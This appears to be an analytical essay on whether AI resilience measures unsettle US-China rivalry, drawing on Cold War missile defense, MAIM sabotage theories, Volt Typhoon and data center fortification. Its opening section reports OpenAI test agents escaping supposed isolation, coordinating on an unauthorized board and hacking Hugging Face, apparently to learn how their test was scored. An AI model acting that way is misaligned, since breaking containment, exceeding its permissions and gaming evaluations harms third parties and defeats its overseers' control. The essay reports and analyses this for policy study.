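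In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The agents were supposedly cut off from the outside world, but between July 11 and 13 they broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website lets people share AI models. No person had ordered the attack. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored.

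According to *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*, Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the incident was "the responsibility of the OpenAI management, not a bunch of agents". He seems right about liability, but OpenAI's managers didn't want the attack, and no government was involved.

The incident makes the innocent explanation for AI resilience more plausible. A Chinese planner who sees American companies tightening their networks in the autumn of 2026 knows what happened to them that summer. Chinese companies have a similar reason to tighten theirs, since several publish their models on Hugging Face and would have been harmed if the agents had done more damage there.

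The timing also shows how an accident could start a quarrel between states. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and OpenAI concluded on July 20 that its own agents had probably carried it out. If the victim had been a Chinese bank, officials in Beijing might have spent a week investigating an attack from American computers that nobody in the United States could explain. A bank with good defenses would have kept the agents out, and neither government would have faced that uncertainty.

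### Criminals and spies use the same openings

An innocent purpose did not make missile interceptors harmless to rival states, so it can't make software defenses harmless either. Fixing a flaw to keep out criminals also keeps out any foreign spies who were using it. Software defense does resemble Sentinel, but less closely than it first appears.

Missile interceptors built for a small enemy also threatened a large one, because a first strike could shrink the large one's arsenal to a size the interceptors could handle. A first strike couldn't reduce a great power's hackers to the strength of a criminal gang. They work on ordinary computers, can move to another building, and would keep most of their knowledge after a surprise attack on their offices. So hospital defenses that can stop only criminals still wouldn't stop a rival state's hackers, even if the hospital's government attacked first.

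Better defenses could still close off a state's access directly. Suppose a hospital's software has 100 flaws. Eighty are publicly known and have patches, and criminals can use any the hospital has not patched. A foreign intelligence service can use those too, plus the other 20, which its own staff found.

| What the hospital does | Flaws open to criminals | Flaws open to foreign spies |
|---|---|---|
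| Nothing | 80 | 100 |
| Installs nine in ten of the patches | 8 | 28 |
| Also uses AI to find and fix 15 of the 20 secret flaws | 8 | 13 |

Ordinary patching closes 90 percent of the criminals' openings. It also closes 72 of the spies' openings, but it leaves all 20 of their secret flaws, and an intruder may need only one opening. The AI search doesn't affect these criminals, but it removes three quarters of the spies' secret flaws. A rival's planner could fairly ask why a hospital that worried only about criminals would pay for the search.

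Criminals will get the same tools. If AI helped a gang find 10 of the 20 secret flaws, installing nine in ten of the patches would leave the gang with 18 openings instead of 8. The hospital would then need the AI search even if there were no foreign spies. As hacking tools spread, the search becomes easier to justify and the spies lose more of their access.

The spies may mind this a good deal, but the hospital hasn't gained any ability to hurt their country.

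Recovery measures work regardless of what caused the harm. A spare transformer can replace one wrecked by a storm, a criminal or an enemy air force. But the number of spares limits how much they help in a war. A utility that keeps five for storms and criminals would quickly run out if an enemy destroyed 50 transformers. Monitoring sewage for a germ that escaped from a laboratory does not keep out spies.

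### Reagan's offer to share

One way to reassure a rival about a defense is to share it. In March 1983, Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research program that he hoped would lead to weapons on the ground and in space that could make nuclear missiles obsolete. He promised several times to share the results with the Soviet Union.

Mikhail Gorbachev didn't believe Reagan's offer to share missile defense. At their summit in Reykjavik in October 1986, Gorbachev pointed out that the United States would not even sell the Soviets oil equipment, machine tools or dairy machinery. He said that sharing missile defense would amount to a second American revolution. Reagan insisted that he meant it. He also argued that the shield would protect against small enemies, comparing it to the gas masks that countries had kept after they banned poison gas, in case a madman used it anyway.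 Gorbachev replied that he had heard about gas masks and maniacs many times. The summit ended without an agreement because Reagan would not confine the program to the laboratory.

Reagan was probably sincere in promising to share the missile shield, but Gorbachev had good reasons to doubt the promise. The technology did not exist, and Reagan had little more than two years left in office, so a later president would have had to keep his word. Sharing a working shield would also have been dangerous for the United States. An enemy that knows how an interceptor picks out warheads can design better decoys, so the Pentagon would have been giving the Soviets the information most useful for defeating its own system.

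A vaccine still protects a country's people when a rival has it too. In the 1950s the American virologist Albert Sabin gave samples of his new polio vaccine to Soviet colleagues, who tested it on millions of people. Their results helped persuade American officials to license it. The Soviet Union later donated more than a billion doses of smallpox vaccine to a worldwide campaign, and an American doctor, D. A. Henderson, ran the World Health Organization's part of it. Throughout this period, the two governments were aiming nuclear weapons at each other. Each still benefited when the other's people were protected, since an American is less likely to catch polio from a traveler who has been vaccinated.

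A published patch for software that both countries use is even easier to share. A Chinese engineer can install it without trusting an American president or waiting for his successor, which avoids the difficulty Gorbachev had with Reagan's offer.

Protection against accidents can help a rival in a similar way. In the early 1960s the Kennedy administration let the Soviets know about the coded locks it was putting on nuclear weapons, hoping they would install their own. Americans were safer if a rebellious Soviet officer couldn't fire a warhead. Similarly, if OpenAI published a reliable method for keeping AI agents inside a test and a Chinese laboratory adopted it, Chinese agents would be less likely to harm American websites.

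But governments don't always share what they could. In January 2020 the Chinese virologist Zhang Yongzhen and his colleagues published the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus. The next day, Chinese authorities closed his laboratory for "rectification". Within two days of the publication, the American company Moderna and government scientists had settled on a vaccine design, but China never approved Moderna's vaccine for its general public.

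Shared software may also become less common. In 2022 the Chinese government told state-owned companies to replace foreign software with Chinese products by 2027. Fewer American patches would then be useful to Chinese companies, although the methods engineers used to find the flaws might still help them. But the US government is least willing to share those methods, because they are useful for attacks.

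### What the US-China dialogue has produced

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI, and in September 2026 the two governments agreed to turn such talks into a formal dialogue. After meeting the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York on September 20, Bessent said that the United States had proposed a way for each country to notify the other of AI incidents. He wanted "a shared vision of common goals and common threats", according to the Tribune's *US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China*. The next day he listed possible common threats, including uncontrollable agents and cyberattacks by non-state actors. AI resilience is supposed to address similar dangers.

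Trump and Xi Jinping approved the idea at their Washington summit that week. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House expected the new dialogue to meet by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both governments' statements, which match closely. Each government promised to exchange views on risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. The main difference was that the Americans wrote "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and the Chinese wrote "AI".

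Trump also made clear that he would not share much. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes his explanation: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." He thought the United States was at least a year ahead. His remarks seem to have been about AI technology in general, and they don't rule out publishing patches or warning China about an attack. But they resemble the American reluctance to share technology that Gorbachev complained about when he brought up dairy equipment.

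On November 10 Bessent described a fuller agenda. He expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), public statements still included nothing about who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after a warning.

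The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19, three days after the Commerce Department had tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the Chinese account promised more cooperation on AI, but that there was no major breakthrough. Bessent afterward said the two sides had also agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that this did not appear in any written statement.

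That understanding concerns how the two armed forces use AI and does little about criminals or runaway agents. On those shared threats, the public results by late November were an agreed channel and a promise to keep talking. The two governments do not seem to have published a joint list of dangers or a plan to exchange defenses. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent still argued that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best protection against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using.

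Two months is not long for a new diplomatic channel, and there is an encouraging precedent from the Cold War. In September 1971, eight months before they signed the ABM Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other at once of any accidental or unauthorized incident that might set off a nuclear weapon. They also agreed to give notice before testing missiles that would fly beyond their own territory toward the other country. An AI agreement would also need to specify what must be reported, starting with whether an American company must tell Beijing when its AI agents have broken into a Chinese network, and how soon.

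## Whether AI rivals depend on a mutual vulnerability that defenses could upset

McNamara expected Soviet planners to react to a defense of Chicago because they counted on being able to destroy the city. AI rivals might also rely on each other's weaknesses, since a government can do so without saying so in a treaty. The United States and China might rely on nuclear retaliation, on being able to wreck each other's AI projects, or on hidden access to each other's power and water systems. But no government has announced that it counts on anything similar in AI, so AI resilience might have no balance to upset.

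### Nuclear retaliation

Software patches and vaccine stockpiles do not stop nuclear warheads. A country emboldened by these defenses to coerce a nuclear-armed rival would still face ruin if it pushed that rival too far. Such defenses therefore leave in place the main vulnerability of the Cold War, which was to nuclear attack, unless AI ends it in some other way.

In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argued that AGI could end mutual nuclear vulnerability only by making possible a strike that destroyed all of a rival's nuclear weapons, or a nearly perfect defense against them. He thought both unlikely. The attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, missile trucks, bombers and hidden stockpiles at about the same moment, in a plan with thousands of uncertain steps. If the plan had only 1,000 steps, each worked 99.9 percent of the time, and one failure spoiled it, it would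 succeed about 37 percent of the time. The attacker could not learn the real success rates because it could not rehearse the attack.

Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace reached a similar conclusion in an interview with 80,000 Hours. They thought submarines would be especially hard to find because the search area covers tens of millions of square miles, seawater blocks radar, and nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. AI could help a navy combine faint clues from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellite images of wakes, but the other navy could respond by playing recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. Winter-Levy said that one submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker who missed even one submarine could hardly claim to have won.

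AI could help more with finding missile trucks. American agencies probably already collect more images and intercepted signals than their analysts can examine, and China parades its launchers through Beijing, which gives a computer plenty of pictures to learn from. But Lalwani pointed out that the trucks' owner can respond cheaply by hanging netting over roads or building decoys.

The two were least certain about hacking. An attacker who cut the links between a government and its missiles might gain enough time to destroy the missiles. But testing the malicious software on the real network could look like the start of a war, and a simulation would be accurate only if the attacker knew the real network well. Some command bunkers are 700 meters underground, and Britain's submarines carry a sealed letter that may tell the commander to retaliate if he concludes the country has been destroyed.

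Specialists disagree about how effective a first strike would have to be. When Rodriguez interviewed Winter-Levy in November 2025, she thought that being hit by five nuclear weapons was very different from being hit by 300. He replied that many academics think that if even a tenth of the Russian or Chinese arsenal got through, the damage would be so great that destroying the rest would hardly matter. American policy has long been based on the view that losing two cities is much better than losing 20. This is close to the disagreement between Bundy and Brennan over missile defense, and better AI won't settle it, because it depends on what leaders are willing to lose.

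### What a large lead in AI could change

Pimpale (2026) is more worried. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* argues that countries have kept the ability to retaliate more because defeating it is too expensive than because it is physically impossible. By the mid-2030s, he thinks, AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold, and a country with a large lead would get the savings while its rivals did not. It could then afford radar satellites to look for submarine wakes, underwater drones to follow the submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. More accurate missiles would also let it use smaller warheads, so it might expect an attack to kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions. That would weaken one of the reasons leaders have had for not attacking.

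His argument depends on the cost-exchange ratio, as McNamara's did. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the defender loses the race. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000, the defender would win easily, but that would be a hundredfold cut and he forecasts a tenfold one.

| Cut in the interceptor's cost | Price of one interceptor | What the defender spends for each dollar the attacker spends |
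|---|---|---|
| None | $10 million | $10.00 |
| Threefold | $3.3 million | $3.33 |
| Tenfold | $1 million | $1.00 |
| Hundredfold | $100,000 | $0.10 |

The table assumes that each interceptor stops one missile. If the defender fires four interceptors at each missile, then even after a tenfold cost cut it spends four dollars for every dollar the attacker spends, and decoys would raise that ratio.

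A tenfold cut may be optimistic. Pimpale found in the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, that between 31 and 51 percent of their spending went on producing what they sell, and the rest on research, administration and similar work. If AI did all of that other work for free, total costs would fall only about two- to threefold. For a tenfold cut, production would have to become much cheaper too. He gave some reasons to expect that. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost more than $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand, and military contractors spend heavily on paperwork that AI could do.

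Even a perfect missile shield might not prevent nuclear retaliation. Fearon noted that a government could smuggle small nuclear weapons into its rival's territory, the way traffickers smuggle drugs, or send them into ports on underwater drones. Russia is already developing a long-range nuclear torpedo called Poseidon, partly out of concern about American missile defense. One of Fearon's correspondents suggested that if submarines became easy to detect in the oceans, the great powers could keep missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai.

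Pimpale is more persuasive about what governments might do if they merely believed their ability to retaliate was in danger. They could build more weapons, prepare to launch on the first warning of an attack, or try to damage the AI leader's data centers and chip supply. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, added "dead hand" systems, which would launch a country's missiles automatically. Winter-Levy had similar worries, although he expects countries to keep the ability to retaliate. Measures that protect missiles can also make accidents more likely. For example, missile trucks that drive faster are harder to hit but more likely to crash.

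Some of this buildup is under way, for reasons that go well beyond AI. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, wrote that the United States, China and Russia are all upgrading their arsenals to close what they see as gaps in deterrence.

The speed of AI progress matters because a threatened country needs time to respond. Winter-Levy distinguished building projects, which a rival can see, from better analysis of intelligence that a country already collects, which a rival can't see. A rival would notice tens of thousands of new interceptors in orbit, but perhaps not that an American computer had become much better at finding missile trucks in old satellite photographs.

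McNamara's objection would still apply to a missile shield that AI made cheap and reliable, such as a working Golden Dome, but not to spare transformers or food stocks. Those might keep some survivors alive, but a rival could still devastate the country.

Resilience that protects nuclear systems from AI would strengthen a government's ability to retaliate. Lalwani recommended that governments search their nuclear systems for flaws that advanced AI could exploit, especially in cyberspace. In Schelling's terms, fixing them protects weapons rather than people. A government that trusts its launch orders to get through has less reason to build a "dead hand" that retaliates automatically or to let junior officers fire missiles. Washington and Beijing should each want the other to fix such flaws, though neither would let the other inspect its software.

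The threat of nuclear retaliation also has limits. Goldstein and Salib pointed out that American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the United States would not risk its own destruction over that war. They doubted that Washington could credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. In such disputes, a government may rely on other ways to hurt its rival.

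### Is sabotage already the rule?

Hendrycks and colleagues think the great powers already live under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which they call "the default regime". They argue that nobody can currently protect an above-ground data center from hypersonic missiles, and that building one underground would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and could bring the project's cost to several hundred billion dollars. A rival could still bribe an underground data center's staff, hack its computers or sabotage the site during construction.

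This is fairly good evidence that AI projects are vulnerable. It doesn't show that governments rely on the vulnerability to feel safe, or that the threat of sabotage would stop anyone.

Mazarr doubts that the threat is credible. He wrote that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He also thinks MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War, since it would keep each side constantly ready to strike first.

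*Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes a related objection, that sabotage may delay an AI project without stopping it. The essay favors deterrence that would prevent advanced AI development altogether. Stuxnet, the software that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of the machines it could have, and AI developers can restore a saved copy of a model if somebody corrupts it. *Refining MAIM* also reports that American and Chinese players in tabletop exercises commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects, but describes no observed case in which this stopped one. If sabotage costs a project one month in every four, two years of work takes 32 months. A government that expects the project to let it dominate the world will probably accept that delay.

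The threat could instead include broader punishment, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI. MIRI's essay warns that this would be much more dangerous. Wildeford and Delaney noted that the 2018 American nuclear policy review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of an American lead in AI to the risk of nuclear war.

MAIM also needs a threshold for attacking. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI progress comes in small steps. If AI systems do 10 percent of a company's research this year, 30 percent next year and 60 percent the year after, it is unclear in which year a rival should attack. Hendrycks has suggested a definite line, when thousands of AI systems do AI research with no people involved. He expects that stage to last months and to be visible from outside. MIRI's essay objects that this line comes at the last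 possible moment, and notes that others think the process could move too fast for any response.

A foreign government may not know when a rival is about to reach the threshold. AI companies often can't predict how good their next model will be at finding software flaws, and users can make a finished model more capable by giving it new tools. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage would give governments leverage to demand inspections. MIRI's essay calls this circular, because a government would need to know what its rival was doing before it could threaten to respond, and would need to make threats to find out. Mazarr expects each side to watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia".

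Mueller argued that a country losing the race might accept an exchange in which both sides lose their data centers, because the leader would lose more. This supports MAIM, since the leader could not prevent sabotage just by threatening to respond in kind. But it also makes MAIM less like nuclear deterrence, in which both sides have about as much to lose.

A defender of the paper, replying beneath Wildeford and Delaney's article, conceded that the paper could have been clearer about whether it was describing the world or recommending a policy. The defender separated the claim that large AI projects are now exposed to sabotage by powerful states from the claim that governments should agree to keep them exposed. This version of the argument is easier to defend, but it drops the claim that a stable standoff already exists.

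So far, AI rivals don't appear to be in a standoff. MIRI's essay asked why, apart from export limits, nobody had seen threats or sabotage against AI progress. Perhaps the danger hasn't seemed close enough, or perhaps some sabotage has stayed secret. Mazarr thinks neither Washington nor Beijing expects a sudden strategic defeat. If he is right, a company that fortified its data center now would take little away from a rival that wasn't planning to attack it.

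That could change within a few years. If Pimpale's forecast came true, a country that feared for its nuclear deterrent might see the leader's data centers as the source of the danger. He thinks sabotage would work only if it came early, so a country that saw the danger only after the leader had moved its data centers underground would be too late.

### Chinese hackers in American utilities

Governments already seem to value hidden access to a rival's infrastructure. In February 2024 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency reported that Chinese state-sponsored hackers, in a campaign called Volt Typhoon, had entered the networks of American communications, energy, transportation and water organizations, including some in Guam, a Pacific territory with major military bases. They had kept access to some of these networks for at least five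 years.

The hackers hid by using administrative tools already on the networks, which made their activity look like routine maintenance. The agencies thought the choice of targets made little sense for ordinary spying, and concluded with high confidence that the hackers were preparing to disrupt physical equipment in a major crisis or war. One victim was the public power and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, a town of about 10,000 people. The security company Dragos found that the hackers had been inside the utility's network for more than 300 days.

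China denied responsibility for the intrusions, and a Chinese government cybersecurity center blamed a criminal ransomware group. But *The Wall Street Journal* reported in April 2025 that at a private meeting in Geneva four months earlier, Chinese officials had linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan. The Americans who attended took this as an indirect admission.

In their public threat assessment for 2024, American intelligence agencies described what such access might be for. If Beijing thought a major conflict with the United States was imminent, it would consider cyberattacks on American infrastructure to deter military action by slowing decisions in Washington, causing panic and interfering with troop movements. On this account, China may see American vulnerability partly as a source of deterrence, so an American utility that removes the hackers could be removing a deterrent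 that China relies on.

Access to American utilities could make Beijing more or less likely to start a war, depending on what it wants. Suppose Chinese leaders are considering an invasion of Taiwan, which they value at 50 units if the United States stays out and at a loss of 50 if it intervenes. With the access, they put the chance of intervention at 40 percent. The expected value of invading is a gain of 10 (60 percent of 50, minus 40 percent of 50), so they invade. Without the access, they put the chance at 60 percent and expect a loss of 10, so they don't. In this example, better utility security in Littleton and a few hundred places like it helps prevent a war, even though Chinese leaders are unhappy about it.

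If Chinese leaders instead have no wish to invade but fear that Taiwan will declare independence with American support, securing American utilities could alarm them. They thought the risk of blackouts in the United States made Washington cautious. Once that risk is gone, they may expect Washington to take more risks, and may buy more missiles or decide to act before things get worse. The patches that prevented an invasion in the other case would make Beijing more nervous in this one. American officials can't be sure which description fits, and Chinese leaders may have both motives.

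Timing also matters, because hackers who expect to lose their access may use it first. Evicting them during a blockade of Taiwan could provoke the attack it was meant to prevent. They have much less reason to strike if they are evicted in a quiet year. In 2024 the agencies recommended ordinary maintenance: installing patches, strengthening sign-in procedures, keeping better records of network activity and replacing equipment that manufacturers no longer support. Utilities that do this every year avoid a sudden change that could alarm Beijing.

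Beijing also has weaker grounds for complaint than Moscow had about interceptors. It denies that the access exists, so it can hardly ask Washington to preserve it. Even without the access, Chinese missiles can reach Guam and Chinese nuclear weapons can reach the American mainland, whereas the Soviets had no substitute for being able to retaliate.

It isn't clear how mutual this vulnerability is. In 2019 *The New York Times* reported that the United States had placed potentially disruptive software inside Russia's power grid. In October 2025 China accused the National Security Agency of breaking into the center that keeps the country's official time. The public record doesn't show how much access American agencies have to Chinese utilities, or whether they would use it in a war over Taiwan.

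Fearon saw a small benefit when neither side knows whether hackers have got into its military networks. Neither can be confident that a complicated operation will work, so starting a war looks riskier. An AI that could clear every intruder out of one country's networks while disabling its rival's would remove that doubt for one side, though he didn't know whether this was realistic. His concern is with command systems and sensors. It could also apply to a port or railway that moves troops, but not to a clinic's computers.

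### Is a data center more like a silo or a city?

Mazarr wants the United States to hide, disperse, harden and actively defend its AI infrastructure so that no rival could hope to cripple it in a surprise attack. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to agree not to fortify their AI infrastructure. Both draw on the Cold War, but Mazarr compares this infrastructure to retaliatory forces that were protected from attack, while Hendrycks and colleagues compare it to cities that were left undefended.

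By Schelling's reasoning, armoring missile silos promotes stability, but armoring cities could undermine it. Hendrycks and colleagues compare data centers to silos, but only to recommend building them far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

Neither comparison fits every data center, because the buildings do different work.

| What the data center mainly does | Closest Cold War comparison | What protecting it does to a rival |
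|---|---|---|
| Runs military communications and cyber defenses | A silo or command bunker | Reduces the reward for striking first |
| Runs services for hospitals, banks and power companies | A city | Removes a target, but leaves the population exposed to nuclear weapons |
| Trains a model that might give its owner lasting dominance | A factory for first-strike weapons | Removes a chance to stop the project |

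Mazarr's comparison works well for the top row. If an army needs a data center to find its own units or fend off hackers, an enemy would gain a lot by destroying it at the start of a war. Armoring the data center makes that attack less attractive, and it helps the owner attack others no more than a protected silo does.

The comparison with missile silos fails for AI training projects because the projects change over time. A missile is no more dangerous after another year in its silo, but a model may be much more dangerous after another year of training, so protecting the project gives its owner time to finish something the rival fears. Even silos were reassuring only if the missiles inside were suited to retaliation, and American strategists doubted that Soviet missiles with several warheads were.

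Mazarr could answer that no single project will produce lasting dominance, because AI will advance gradually and unevenly. If so, the bottom row is nearly empty and most fortification is harmless. Hendrycks and colleagues think AI systems that design their own successors could turn a small lead into a large one, which would make the bottom row the most important. They and Mazarr therefore disagree about fortification largely because they disagree about how fast AI will improve.

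A rival also has to know what a data center is being used for. The same chips can answer a hospital's questions in the morning and help train a new model at night. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argued that military and civilian AI are often functionally identical, so checking on one would expose secrets about the other. They proposed that leading states and companies form a cartel to enforce visible differences, such as separate hardware for military systems. But knowing that a data center is civilian wouldn't tell a rival whether it is a threat, since a private company might be running the training project that the rival fears most.

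Hendrycks and colleagues suggest having an AI inspect data centers. It would examine a center's code and commands on site and report only whether the center was creating a forbidden kind of model, so no human inspector would learn what a saboteur needs to know. They admit the idea is speculative. If it worked, a government could offer to have its data centers inspected in return for the right to protect them, and its rival would have less reason to insist on being able to destroy them.

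Leaving data centers exposed on purpose would be difficult. Mueller noted that the American AI industry is large, has many duplicate parts and belongs to several private companies. The government would have to persuade those companies to stay vulnerable to attack. He also pointed out that American cities stayed exposed to missiles far more because of physics than because Americans wanted to be vulnerable. Physical limits may not keep data centers exposed if companies learn to train large models across many sites.

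Spreading data centers out may alarm a rival less than fortifying them. With many small data centers, hospitals and command posts can keep running even if an enemy destroys some of the centers. The largest training projects have usually worked best with huge numbers of chips close together, so scattering the chips makes a bid for dominance somewhat harder. One enormous bunker full of chips would worry a rival much more, because it could protect that kind of project.

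Governments could also allow a limited number of chips to be protected, as the ABM Treaty allowed a limited number of interceptors. Suppose a country has a million advanced chips and needs 50,000 of them to run its command networks and cyber defenses in an emergency. It puts 50,000 underground and leaves the rest exposed. If training a superintelligence would take 500,000 chips three months, the protected chips alone would need 30 months, which would give a rival a long time to notice and respond.

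But if researchers find a way to train the same model with a tenth of the computing, the chips in the bunker can train it in three months. That moves the bunker from the top row of the table to the bottom one, even though the country has added no chips and broken no promise. The two governments would have to lower the limit as training needed less computing, perhaps every year, until it fell below the 50,000 chips that the country needs for its defense.
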